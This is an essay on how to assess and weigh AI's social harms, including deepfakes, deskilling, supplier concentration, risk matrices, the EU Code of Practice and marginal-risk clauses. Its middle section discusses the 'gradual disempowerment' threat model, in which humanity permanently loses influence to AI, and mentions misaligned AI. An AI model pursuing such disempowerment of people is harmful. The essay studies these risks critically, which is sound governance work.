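Forgeries are better documented than their effect on trust. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), a report by experts from universities, companies and public bodies, describes a deepfake video that circulated before Ireland's 2025 presidential election and falsely claimed that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. The platform removed the video after people reported it, and Connolly won the election.

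The same report cites a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The monitor recorded about 2,700 media-reported AI incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. It collects news stories and classifies them automatically, so the rise partly reflects how much journalists write about AI. It also covers a wide range of incidents, from fraud to disputes over automated decisions, and doesn't measure whether judges or voters now doubt genuine evidence.

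### Dependence

Suppose a tax office gives its staff a model that drafts decisions. Junior officials stop working through difficult cases, so they don't learn to recognise a bad decision. The senior officials who can recognise one eventually retire. Staff still approve the drafts, but they can no longer tell when one is wrong, so the office has handed its judgement to the model without anyone deciding to.

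An office can measure this by having staff decide a random sample of cases each year without the tool. The share of drafts that staff reject is less informative, because it falls both when the tool improves and when staff stop paying attention.

The best experimental evidence here comes from schools. The World Internet Conference cites a study of nearly 1,000 high school students, some of whom practised mathematics with an AI tutor that could give them the answers. These students did better while practising, but after they lost the tool, they scored about 17% lower in examinations than students who had not used AI. This is good evidence that people can perform better with a tool while learning less, but weaker evidence about officials with 20 years of experience, who already have the skill and might lose it slowly or not at all.

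### Concentration of power

Concentration begins with ordinary purchasing, when many institutions buy the same few models and lay off the people or cancel the systems that could replace those models. If a supplier then fails, raises its prices or changes its model, it affects all its customers at once. The supplier's owners, or a government that can put pressure on them, may also gain influence over decisions that separate institutions used to make.

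For each important task, an assessor can record how many suppliers could do it and how long the institution would need to switch. A ministry with three interchangeable suppliers is much better off than one with a single supplier and no staff who remember the old procedure.

According to a 2025 report by the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, a small number of companies supply most of the specialised chips, cloud services and pretrained models behind generative AI, and there are few alternatives. The World Internet Conference warns that one disruption could therefore affect many financial institutions at once. An assessor should record this as evidence of exposure to a harm, not as a harm that has happened.

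### How two international reports rate social effects

The World Internet Conference divides AI risks into five areas and rates the evidence and severity of each. It rates the current harm from "Social Cognition and Structural Risks", which include effects on employment, education and independent judgement, as limited but says it accumulates over time. It rates the harm to the information environment as already substantial, and finds that methods for detecting and tracing synthetic content remain unreliable. Institutions fall under both areas, so a reader who looks only at the "limited" rating would miss much of the concern about public trust.

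These ratings are qualitative, with no numerical thresholds. For effects that build up slowly, the report recommends long-term monitoring and early adjustment, such as changes to teaching or support for people who have to change jobs.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats effects on the labour market and on human autonomy as systemic risks, separate from misuse and malfunctions. It finds that acceptable levels of risk are especially hard to set when the effects are spread across society. It also warns that defence in depth, in which several independent safeguards back each other up, may work less well against systemic risks than against accidents or misuse. This is plausible, since a content filter that blocks requests for malware would not keep a tax office from relying too much on a helpful model.

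### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most far-reaching argument about dependence. According to the paper, economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, partly because people control them explicitly, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems have needed people to do the work.

A state, for example, needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it has had reason to educate them and avoid provoking them too much. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and officials can refuse an order they find monstrous. In the American economy, about 60% of output has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Companies serve people largely because people have wages to spend.

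AI could weaken citizens' influence over the state even if nobody commits a harmful act and no AI system seeks power. If AI does work more cheaply than people, each employer has a reason to use it, and those who refuse lose business to those who don't. Wages shrink as a share of income, and the state comes to rely on taxing AI profits. It then has less reason to listen to citizens whose work it no longer needs. People can still vote, but the state can more easily ignore their votes when they can't put pressure on it by striking, withholding taxes or refusing to serve.

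Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce each other. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which makes further automation easier. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people no longer depend on employers, but they depend entirely on the state. Kulveit and colleagues believe the process could end in a permanent loss of human influence, and possibly in extinction. They also believe nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) connects this with individual users' reliance on a chatbot's judgement, but treats the society-wide scenario as more permanent and structural.

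The closest historical evidence comes from rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue and so need their citizens less. They often give citizens little say. But Norway has a great deal of oil money and remains a democracy, probably because it was one before it found the oil. Strong institutions may therefore survive a loss of economic dependence on citizens, at least for some decades. The comparison understates the danger in one respect, though, because oil states still need human soldiers and officials.

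### Objections and replies

The post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety research, objects that people would lose their wages but not their property. If AI systems own nothing, all the income they produce goes to the humans who own them. If they do earn money, governments can tax it.

However, ownership and taxation both depend on the state. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on investments or benefits has no other income if the state takes them away. Most people also own little capital. Even according to the post, economic power would probably become very concentrated, though some humans would keep it.

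It also asks how the leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies could lose control even if their AI systems did what they wanted and told them the truth. Its guess is that this is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend. One reply is that formal power can become empty. For example, Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, though he has almost no say in them. However, British monarchs lost much of their power through rebellion and war, and people noticed at the time.

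Who is right about this matters less for an assessment of institutions, because courts and parliaments that serve only a few hundred owners and officials have already failed everyone else.

The post's most practical objection is that people will have time to respond to a gradual harm, with better evidence and perhaps with help from AI. This is a good reason to monitor now and keep some remedies for later. It is less convincing as a reason to wait, because in this scenario people lose the means of responding as the harm grows, including strikes, which work only while employers need workers.

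*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out organised opposition and social conflict, which have changed the course of earlier technologies. This criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues discuss whether the state, the economy and culture could keep each other in check, and explain why they doubt it. But their general argument doesn't show that these checks would fail. If unions, professions and voters resist early, the outcome could be a ban, a compromise or a violent conflict, and an assessor should write scenarios for these too.

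### Are institutions already failing?

Hartzog and Silbey, who teach law at Boston University, argue that AI undermines expertise because people hand over tasks they would have learned from. They also say it cuts decisions short by removing moments of reflection and conflict, and isolates people who would otherwise work things out together. They call AI "a death sentence for civic institutions", and they think this follows from its present design even when everyone uses it as intended.

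Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects in the abstract of his reply, in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, that those he is answering seem to compare AI with courts and universities as these ought to work. Real institutions are often slow, expensive and closed to outsiders. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect help from a chatbot and no help at all.

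Paul Horwitz, who reviewed the exchange for Jotwell in April 2026, also sees a difference in method. Perlman wants to weigh costs and benefits, while Hartzog and Silbey can be read as treating the collapse of institutions as so disastrous and irreversible that caution should come first. Horwitz notes that respect for institutional roles had weakened well before AI tools arrived, and suggests that AI may be speeding up an existing decline.

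Perlman is right that assessors need a baseline here, as they do in any estimate of marginal risk. Hartzog and Silbey's mechanisms are still worth testing, and their claim is strong enough to test. If AI damages institutions by design, similar offices should get worse after adopting it, and those that use it most should usually get worse the most.

### Attributing a change to AI

The simplest method is to compare a group that AI affects with a similar group that it doesn't. The effect is the change in the affected group minus the change in the comparison group. This works if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. The assessor can't observe that, but can check whether they changed by similar amounts in earlier years.

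Without a comparison group, a long series of measurements from before and after an AI tool's arrival is much better than one figure from each period. It shows whether court delays jumped when the tool arrived or had been rising for years. But other events at the same time may also affect delays. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when many courts were still working through pandemic backlogs, so a jump in delays in 2023 would be weak evidence that ChatGPT caused it.

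Offices often adopt a tool at different times. If delays rise in each office soon after it adopts the tool, a single national event is unlikely to be the reason. However, already struggling offices may adopt first, and an early adopter is a bad comparison for a late one. Suppose the tool lengthens delays by five days in its first year and ten in its second, and that office A adopts it in 2024 and office B in 2025. In 2025 the delay grows by five days in both offices, so comparing them wrongly suggests that the tool had no effect on B. The assessor should compare B with offices that have not adopted the tool yet.

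These methods suit tools that an institution chooses to use. But the public can get a chatbot at any time, and courts don't know who has one. An assessor can instead compare types of case in which a chatbot helps a lot with types in which it helps little. Software that detects AI-written text can roughly estimate the share of filings written with AI if its error rates are known. If it flags 90% of AI texts and 5% of human ones, and flags 22% of filings, the true share is (0.22 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 20%. That share includes some filings that people would have made without AI.

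Job losses can be concentrated in industries exposed to AI without it being clear that AI caused them, as employment figures from South Korea show. The World Internet Conference cites research by the Bank of Korea, which found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026. Industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 268,000 of the lost jobs, or 94%, while employment among people in their fifties grew in the same industries. The bank could not separate the effect of AI from other changes in hiring. The 94% would also be weaker evidence of an effect from AI if these industries employed most young workers before the decline.

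### A tribunal whose caseload doubles

Suppose a tribunal hears appeals from people whose disability benefits the government has refused. It received 10,000 appeals in 2024 and 20,000 in 2026. Between those years, chatbots became popular, but the government also tightened the rules, so more people had a refusal to appeal.

Caseworkers, who may not use AI, write the appeals for claimants under 18. Adults write their own. The new rules affected both groups.

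| Who writes the appeal | 2024 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 2,000 | 3,200 | 60% |
| Claimants | 8,000 | 16,800 | 110% |
| Total | 10,000 | 20,000 | 100% |

If claimants' own appeals had also grown by 60%, there would have been 12,800. The 4,000 appeals above that number are the estimated effect of AI. The remaining 6,000 of the 10,000 extra appeals have other causes, mainly the new rules. If the 60% is off by up to ten percentage points either way, the estimated effect of AI ranges from 3,200 to 4,800 appeals.

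According to a survey, half of the adults, or 8,400 people, used a chatbot. More than half of these people would have appealed anyway, so an assessor who attributed all their appeals to AI would report more than double its actual effect.

The tribunal can decide 15,000 appeals a year. With 20,000 appeals, its backlog grows by 5,000 a year, which is four months' work. Without AI, there would have been 16,000 appeals and the backlog would have grown by 1,000, which is 80% less. Without the new rules, there would have been at most 14,000 appeals and the backlog would not have grown, which is a 100% reduction. When several causes push an institution past its limit, these percentages can add up to more than 100%, so they should not be treated as shares of the blame. The assessor should instead report what would happen to the backlog if each cause were absent.

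The extra appeals also have benefits. In 2024 adults won 40% of their appeals, and in 2026 they won 37%. At the old rate, 12,800 appeals would have produced 5,120 successes, but the actual number was about 6,200. If the chatbots did not change the outcome for people who would have appealed anyway, nearly 1,100 people received money that the law owed them because AI helped them ask for it. About 27% of the extra appeals succeeded, which is lower than the usual rate but still substantial.

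Banning AI-written appeals would slow the growth of the backlog but take this money away again. If an appeal costs $300 to decide, the tribunal could instead handle the additional 5,000 appeals for $1.5 million a year. The damage is therefore quite small if the government pays for this, but serious if it refuses.

### Why no single model is responsible

Suppose five companies' chatbots each account for 800 of the 4,000 extra appeals. If one company withdrew its model, 90% of the people who used it to appeal would switch to another, and the tribunal would receive only 80 fewer appeals. Each company could truthfully report a marginal effect of 80. The five reported effects would total 400 appeals, a tenth of the 4,000 that withdrawing all five models would prevent.

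The other ways of damaging an institution have the same problem. A judge doubts a recording because of forgeries in general, and an official's skills may decline over several years of using several models. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk without a single responsible agent or defining event. It concludes that much of the management of this risk has to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and looks after people's needs.

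Assessments of individual models should therefore draw on a joint assessment. A regulator or a group of developers could estimate the effect of all comparable models on, say, the courts, compared with a world without such models. Each developer would then report both its share of use and its own marginal effect, which are 800 and 80 in the example. Readers need the larger figure to judge how much the company should contribute to monitoring and repair, and the smaller one to see how little it would achieve by withdrawing alone.

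Most of the data needed to assess effects on institutions don't exist yet. Of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference examined, fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Even good incident reports would miss a slow decline in an institution's performance, so courts and other public bodies would also have to publish waiting times and error rates in a comparable form.

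Each developer still controls some things. A company can make its chatbot check citations before showing them, or limit how many complaints one account can send in a day. It also has more responsibility when its model can do something no rival model can. If one company releases the first agent that finds, writes and files appeals without help, nearly the whole effect is attributable to that release until competitors catch up, because users have no equivalent to switch to.

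## Weighing uncertain social harms against quantified risks

A company about to release a model may have a dollar estimate of the damage from cyberattacks but only a few sentences about harm to elections or courts. The dollar estimate tends to get more attention, even if the sentences describe a larger harm. Assessors can compare these risks in several ways, and the method they choose often determines which risk looks larger.

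### Expected loss in one unit

The most direct method is to express every harm in money and multiply the loss by its yearly probability. The assessor can then add risks together, compare the total with the cost of a safeguard, and spend a limited budget where it prevents the most harm.

Social harms are hard to price. A firm can estimate how much money it would lose in a week without computers, but fair elections have no market price. The cost of repeating a vote includes ballot papers and staff, but not the harm of several years of government by a party that should have lost.

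Deciding whether to adopt a safeguard implies a price for the harm it would prevent, even if the assessor refuses to name one. Suppose a developer rejects a safeguard that costs €10 million a year and would remove a 0.5% yearly chance of a corrupted national election. If the developer considered only costs and harms, it valued avoiding a corrupted election at less than €2 billion. People who can't put a price on that harm may still be able to say whether €2 billion is too little.

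### What a quantified cyber risk rests on

Cybersecurity is one of the areas where researchers have tried hardest to quantify AI risk. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, led the project. Each model estimates the expected yearly loss in US dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the attacks each one attempts in a year, the chance of success and the damage from a successful attack. For simplicity, Murray and colleagues counted only economic damage, although cyberattacks can also cause psychological harm and deaths.

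They first estimated the loss without AI, using past cases and figures from police, government agencies and security companies. These data have gaps because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet.

Murray and colleagues estimated what AI adds by asking experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve certain benchmark tasks. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part. Each expert gave a best guess and a plausible range, discussed the answers with the others, and revised them. This is a version of the Delphi method, a structured way of collecting expert opinion.

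The process is slow and expensive, so the human experts covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

Human and simulated experts gave fairly similar probabilities for the ransomware scenario, differing by less than 6% on average. They differed much more on quantities such as the number of attackers, where the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the two groups' figures for the increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold. Some human experts also gave odd answers. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every task, regardless of difficulty.

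In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models available in October 2025 raised the expected loss. The expected loss from phishing by amateurs rose the most, although neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. The expected loss fell in the other two scenarios, and Murray and colleagues think this is partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which can lower an average even when the best guess stays the same.

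Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They published the figures so that experts could see where they disagree, and figures for manipulation would be just as useful for that purpose. The cyber models do have better data, since nobody has a comparable record of votes lost to manipulation. But their estimates of how much AI adds to the risk come mainly from human or simulated judgement, as an estimate of manipulated votes would. An assessor should therefore not rank a cyber risk above a social one merely because the cyber risk has a dollar estimate.

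### Two risks with almost the same midpoint

The width of a range matters most when an assessor compares a familiar risk with an obscure one. Suppose risk A is a well-studied kind of cyberattack, risk B is election manipulation, and all losses are expressed in euros.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability | 2–4% | 0.1–10% |
| Loss if it happens | €1–3 billion | €0.5–50 billion |
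| Expected yearly loss, from geometric midpoints | €49 million | €50 million |
| Expected yearly loss, from means | €52.5 million | €231 million |

The geometric midpoint is the square root of the product of the lowest and highest values. For B, the midpoints are 1% and €5 billion, so the expected loss is €50 million a year, almost the same as for A.

To calculate the means, the assessor treats each range as log-uniform, which makes every doubling within it equally likely, so B's probability is as likely to be between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%. The mean of a log-uniform range from a to b is (b − a)/ln(b/a). For B, this gives a mean probability of about 2.15% and a mean loss of about €10.75 billion. If the probability and the loss are independent, the assessor can multiply these means to get an expected loss of €231 million, more than four times the figure for A.

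B ranks higher only because less is known about it. If its ranges had the same midpoints but were proportionally as narrow as A's, its expected loss would be about €54 million. Wider ranges raise the mean because they extend further above the midpoint than below it. B's probability can be up to nine percentage points above its 1% midpoint, but at most 0.9 points below it.

At the top of their ranges, A would cost €120 million a year on average, while B would cost €5 billion. This difference is a good reason for caution, and an assessor who looked only at the midpoints would miss it.

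It also makes the result easy to manipulate. A campaigner who wants B to rank higher can double the top of its loss range to €100 billion, which raises the mean to €404 million. A developer who wants B to look smaller can lower the bottom of the probability range from 0.1% to 0.01%, which cuts the mean to €155 million even though it seems like a modest admission of uncertainty. Both changes are hard to refute because there is usually little evidence about the ends of a range.

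The result also depends on the shape of the distribution. If every value in a range is equally likely, instead of every doubling being equally likely, A's expected loss is €60 million and B's is about €1.28 billion.

Multiplying B's mean probability by its mean loss assumes that the two are independent. Suppose instead that B's probability is 10% if the loss is €500 million, 1% if it is €5 billion, and 0.1% if it is €50 billion. Each combination gives an expected loss of €50 million a year, so B no longer ranks above A. This pattern is plausible for manipulation, since it is probably much harder to change a national result than a local one. An assessor who multiplies the means anyway could greatly overestimate B's expected loss.

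### Break-even probabilities

An assessor can avoid some of these problems by asking how likely B would have to be for its expected loss to equal A's. That probability is A's expected loss divided by the loss B would cause if it happened.

| Loss from B | Probability at which B matches A |
|---|---|
| €500 million | 10.5% |
| €5 billion | 1.05% |
| €50 billion | 0.105% |

If risk B would cause a loss of €5 billion, its expected annual loss equals that of risk A when B happens about once in 95 years, or with an annual probability of about 1.05%. Experts who can't agree on B's exact probability may still agree on whether it is above or below 1.05%, which is enough to rank the two risks.

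The table also shows which disagreements affect the ranking. If B would cost €500 million, it ranks below A throughout its probability range, so the assessor can rank them without studying that probability further. If B would cost €50 billion, it ranks above A almost everywhere in the range. The assessor should therefore estimate the loss before trying to refine the probability.

Exaggerating the ends of B's probability range no longer changes the result. But the assessor still has to choose a loss, and the experts' estimates may fall on both sides of the break-even point. In that case, the assessor should report that the ranking is unknown.

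### Risk matrices

Many organisations use a risk matrix, a table with bands of probability on one side and bands of severity on the other. Each cell has a rating, such as low, medium or high. A matrix does not require exact numbers, and people from different fields can fill it in together. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu consider it useful for promoting discussion about which risks are high and which are low.

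Cox (2008) proved in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a risk matrix can rate the smaller of two risks higher. The cells have straight edges, but risks with the same expected loss lie along a curve, because a higher loss can make up for a lower probability. The curve cuts through cells, so some risks in a lower-rated cell can be larger than some in a higher-rated cell.

Suppose a matrix divides probability at 50% and loss at €50 million. It rates a risk as low if both values are low, and as medium if one of them is high.

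| Risk | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | €35 million | €14 million | Low |
| Y | 60% | €15 million | €9 million | Medium |
| Z | 15% | €60 million | €9 million | Medium |

X is the largest risk but has the lowest rating. For all three risks, the percentage and the number of millions add up to 75. Among risks that follow this pattern, every low-rated risk is larger than every medium-rated one, so a manager would do better choosing at random than following the ratings.

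Cox says risk matrices can be "worse than useless" when probability falls as severity rises. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's proof, notes that matrices can misrank risks even when probability and severity are independent.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) gives an example based on an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, which adds up to more than 52 pounds a week. Another spills ten pounds once a week. The matrix arguably rates the first leak as medium and the second as high.

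Matrices can still be useful for a first discussion. If one risk is both more probable and more severe than another, a sensible matrix will not rank it lower. But matrices are least reliable when the probability is uncertain and the loss could be very large, as is often true of social harms.

### Scoring several kinds of harm

Multi-criteria scoring lets an assessor compare harms without expressing them all in money. The UK government's *National Risk Register* combines it with a matrix. The 2026 edition, published on 14 July 2026, includes 87 individual risks and eight linked scenarios. Interference in the democratic process is one of seven new risks, according to Defence Online (2026), so it now appears in the same list as floods and power cuts.

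The UK government explains the method in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). For each risk, officials describe a reasonable worst case, meaning the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then assess its impact on human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. In an earlier edition, the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* scored each dimension from 0 to 5, based on the scope, scale and duration of the harm. According to evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), departments fill in a shared spreadsheet so that they all use the same criteria.

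The most severe consequences determine the overall impact, which ranges from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). This helps social harms count, because averaging would hide severe damage to security among six low scores. Expert panels also review the assessments, so one department's assumptions are less likely to go unchallenged.

But the scales contain value judgements. If a scale gives a certain amount of public disorder the same score as a certain number of deaths, somebody has decided that the two are equally bad. Officials then apply that judgement to every risk, often without discussing it again.

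Comparing the likelihood scores can also be misleading, because officials estimate the chance of a malicious attack over two years but the chance of other events over five. A 3% chance over two years is about 1.5% a year, while the same chance over five years is about 0.6% a year. Both fall into the same band, so an attack on an election can be two and a half times as likely in any given year as a flood with the same score.

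A matrix also cannot show how little anyone knows about a risk. If an assessor applied the Register's bands to yearly probabilities, A would fall within the 1–5% band. B would span four of the five bands, and its midpoint of 1% would lie on the boundary between two of them.

The Register covers acute risks, meaning events that call for a sudden emergency response. The government uses a separate method for chronic risks, which do damage over many years, and counts the evolving effects of AI among them. Departments still have to explain how AI could make acute events worse. This separation is sensible for emergency planning, but it makes a slow loss of trust in the courts harder to compare with a single cyberattack.

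Other scoring systems give each criterion a weight and add up the weighted scores. In a hypothetical example, an assessor scores two risks from 0 to 5 on two criteria.

| Risk | Economic damage | Damage to institutions | Total with equal weights | Total with 70% on the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online fraud | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Election manipulation | 2 | 4 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The top-ranked risk changes from manipulation to fraud when economic damage gets more than 60% of the weight, even though the evidence about both risks stays the same. An assessor who uses weights should therefore report the weight at which the ranking changes, because the total alone suggests more agreement than there is.

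### Thresholds, precaution and fixed limits

Capability thresholds let developers avoid comparing expected losses. Testers can check them before release without guessing how many people will misuse the model. But thresholds for different risks may allow very different amounts of harm. A developer might add safeguards against cyberattacks once the expected loss reaches €50 million a year, but add safeguards against manipulation only once it reaches €5 billion a year. Outsiders would find it hard to notice this gap if the thresholds described only what the model could do.

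*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of 12 companies with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often used words such as "severe" without any measurable condition. The scores involve some judgement, and a company may manage risk better in practice than its documents suggest. Even so, outsiders can't tell whether a company treats its risks consistently unless it says how much risk it accepts.

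The precautionary principle allows people to act against a serious harm before the evidence is complete. It makes most sense when the harm would be hard to reverse and delaying the technology would do little damage. But almost any new technology might do serious harm, and delay can do harm too, such as when a useful medical tool arrives a year late. If assessors invoke precaution whenever they know little, they will restrict the least-studied products most, whether or not these are the most dangerous.

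Precaution can also mean paying for research before making an expensive decision. Suppose a safeguard would prevent risk B completely but cost €100 million a year. The safeguard seems worth buying because B's mean loss is €231 million, but if B's ranges are log-uniform and independent, there is about a 64% chance that B's true expected loss is below €100 million and the safeguard costs more than it saves. Research that settled B's probability and loss beforehand would be worth about €45 million in the first year alone, because the developer could skip the safeguard if it turned out not to be worth its cost. Real research would settle less and be worth less, but its value is still a good argument for a small release with careful study before a large one.

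A developer can also set limits that no benefit may override. For example, it could refuse to release any model that helps users send voters false polling dates, however useful the model is otherwise. Such limits protect people whose losses might be outweighed by gains to others. If a release gives consumers €1 billion in benefits but causes 20,000 people to lose their vote, the total may look favourable, though those people never agreed to the exchange. A fixed limit is also harder to argue away just before a profitable launch.

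However, no developer can guarantee that a model will never help with this. A limit of zero would rule out every release, so the developer has to choose an acceptable failure rate, which again means deciding how much harm to accept. Fixed limits also work badly for gradual harms, such as chatbots damaging public trust, because nobody can identify the conversation at which the damage became too great.

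### What the European Code requires

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* combines several of these methods. Its preamble recognises the precautionary principle, especially where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. The principle's only stated consequence is the modest one that providers should consider where current adoption and research trends are heading when they identify risks.

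Measure 3.4 lets providers estimate each systemic risk in words as well as numbers, so they can enter a risk in a matrix as, for example, "unlikely" and "high".

Measure 4.1, on deciding whether a risk is acceptable, is stricter. Providers have to define risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, though they can add other information, including risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Providers can use other acceptance criteria only if tiers are unsuitable and the risk is not one of the four that all providers must assess.

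Manipulation is one of the four risks on the mandatory list, so a provider can describe the risk in words but must use measurable tiers to decide whether it is acceptable. Damage to the courts is not on the list, so a provider could use another criterion if tiers were unsuitable, such as a limit on the expected growth in backlogs.

This prevents providers from setting manipulation aside on the grounds that it is hard to measure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lacks such tiers, which seems hard to reconcile with Measure 4.1.

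A drawback of the rule is that it pushes providers towards what laboratories can measure. The easiest tier to define is a certain effect in a persuasion trial, but reach and timing can matter more to the harm. Choosing the level is also awkward. AI models have already persuaded people more effectively than elite debaters in text conversations, so leading models may already have reached a tier set at the level of human experts. The provider would then need a higher tier as well.

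A better tier would use the other information that providers are allowed to add. For example, a provider could combine the result of a persuasion trial with the number of people expected to discuss politics with the model, or with the number of fake personas that one customer could run. A very persuasive model that only 500 researchers can use would then be in a lower tier than a slightly less persuasive one with 100 million users.

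Providers must also include a safety margin for errors in the assessment, later changes in the risk, and safeguards that fail. If a tier begins at an effect of 15 points and the trial could be wrong by three points, the provider should treat a result of 12 as having reached the tier. This margin covers only errors in measuring persuasion. The provider would need a separate margin for predictions of how many people the model will reach, which could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

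Measure 4.1 requires providers to judge whether each systemic risk is acceptable and whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable. They therefore need some way to consider cyberattacks and manipulation together. The Code leaves the method to them, so two providers with the same evidence could reach different decisions.

### When a competitor releases a riskier model

Some safety frameworks include marginal-risk clauses, which let a developer relax its safeguards or advance its models' capabilities if a competitor has released a potentially unsafe model. On 17 July 2026, the European Commission's AI Office discussed these clauses with companies that had signed the Code. It said that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) by CADE,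 a civil-society project on digital policy. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports the same position, but neither account explains what would count as exceptional or appropriate.

A reasonable argument supports these clauses. If criminals can already use a competitor's unprotected model, strict safeguards on a similar model may inconvenience honest users without preventing much crime. A careful company might also lose customers to a careless one, which could leave everyone worse off.

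But if many companies have such clauses, each can point to another's lower standards. Suppose each new release can be 10% riskier than the previous release from any company. After ten releases, the risk could reach about 2.6 times the original level, even if every company followed its own rules. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

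The argument for relaxing safeguards is also weaker for some kinds of manipulation than for cybercrime. A criminal can switch to whichever model has the weakest safeguards, but people who use one company's chatbot are not manipulated by another company's. If a company stops testing whether its chatbot exploits lonely users, those users face a new risk, whatever its competitors have released.

The Code already allows one kind of comparison between models. A provider can avoid some duties, such as outside evaluation, if its model is about as safe as, or safer than, a safe reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code or have passed a full assessment. There must also be no other reasonable grounds for believing that its risks are unacceptable, so a competitor's dangerous release would not qualify.

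A company that uses a marginal-risk clause should at least have to show that people are using the competitor's model to cause the harm in question. It should also announce the change, and restore the safeguards if the competitor fixes or withdraws its model. Otherwise a temporary exception could easily become the norm.

### Double counting and benefits

Social harms overlap, so an assessor can easily count the same damage more than once. Suppose a fake video of a bank's collapse causes losses of €200 million. If the assessor counts the full loss under each of manipulation, damage to the information environment and financial instability, the total comes to €600 million.

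Murray and colleagues tried to avoid double counting in their cyber models. They removed scenarios that closely resembled others, and sometimes did not estimate an attacker's ability to evade defences separately because other steps already accounted for it. An assessor of social harms can do something similar by counting damage at the point where someone finally suffers it, for example by losing money, a vote or a fair hearing. Loss of trust can be a separate entry only for damage that does not appear elsewhere.

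An assessor can also count uncertainty twice. B's mean of €231 million is already much higher than its midpoint because its ranges are wide. If the assessor adds a safety margin for the same uncertainty and also invokes precaution, B could look far more dangerous than the evidence supports. The assessor should state which uncertainty each adjustment covers.

Benefits need the same care. Measure 4.1 does not mention them, but a developer deciding on a release will certainly consider them, and may overestimate them because it profits from the release. A benefit estimated at between €10 million and €10 billion has a geometric midpoint of €316 million, but a log-uniform mean of about €1.45 billion. A developer could therefore make a benefit look larger by being vague about it, just as a campaigner could with a harm.

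An assessor who measures a new model's harms against existing tools should measure its benefits the same way, not against a world without AI. If people can already get good legal advice from a chatbot, the assessor should count only the improvement the new model offers.

### Who bears the harm and who sets the weights

A total can hide large differences between the people affected. Suppose one risk costs 10,000 shareholders €1,000 each, and another costs 10,000 disability claimants €1,000 each. Both losses come to €10 million, but the claimants may have to go without food or heating. Assessors can give losses more weight when they fall on poorer people. In a common economic model, an extra euro is worth ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the income. Assessors who do not want to choose a weight can at least report each group's losses separately.

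The people harmed may also live outside the area the assessment covers. The Cabinet Office focuses mainly on domestic effects, which is natural for a national government. But a model released in one country may be used in a hundred others, including some where few people check political claims in the local language. If every government counts only domestic harm and the developer relies on their assessments, no one counts the harm in countries without their own assessment.

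People may agree on all the facts and still disagree about the weights. Experts on elections can estimate how many votes an operation would change, but their expertise does not entitle them to decide how much economic growth a fair election is worth. Developers also have a conflict of interest, because they earn money from a release while other people bear much of the harm.

Elected legislatures have the best claim to set limits and broad priorities, since voters can remove their members. But they are slow, and a government may give too little weight to manipulation that helps it stay in power. Independent regulators and courts can partly guard against this, and panels of ordinary citizens could advise on difficult trade-offs. The Code requires providers to describe whether governments and other outsiders influence their decisions, but it does not require them to let anyone else set the weights.

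Until a public body does so, developers will have to choose the weights. They should publish them and show how the ranking changes under other reasonable weights. If election manipulation ranks above fraud under all of them, people with different values can still agree to deal with it first. If the ranking changes, the developer should explain why it chose its weights, especially when they favour release.

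## Stating the judgement so that it can be tested

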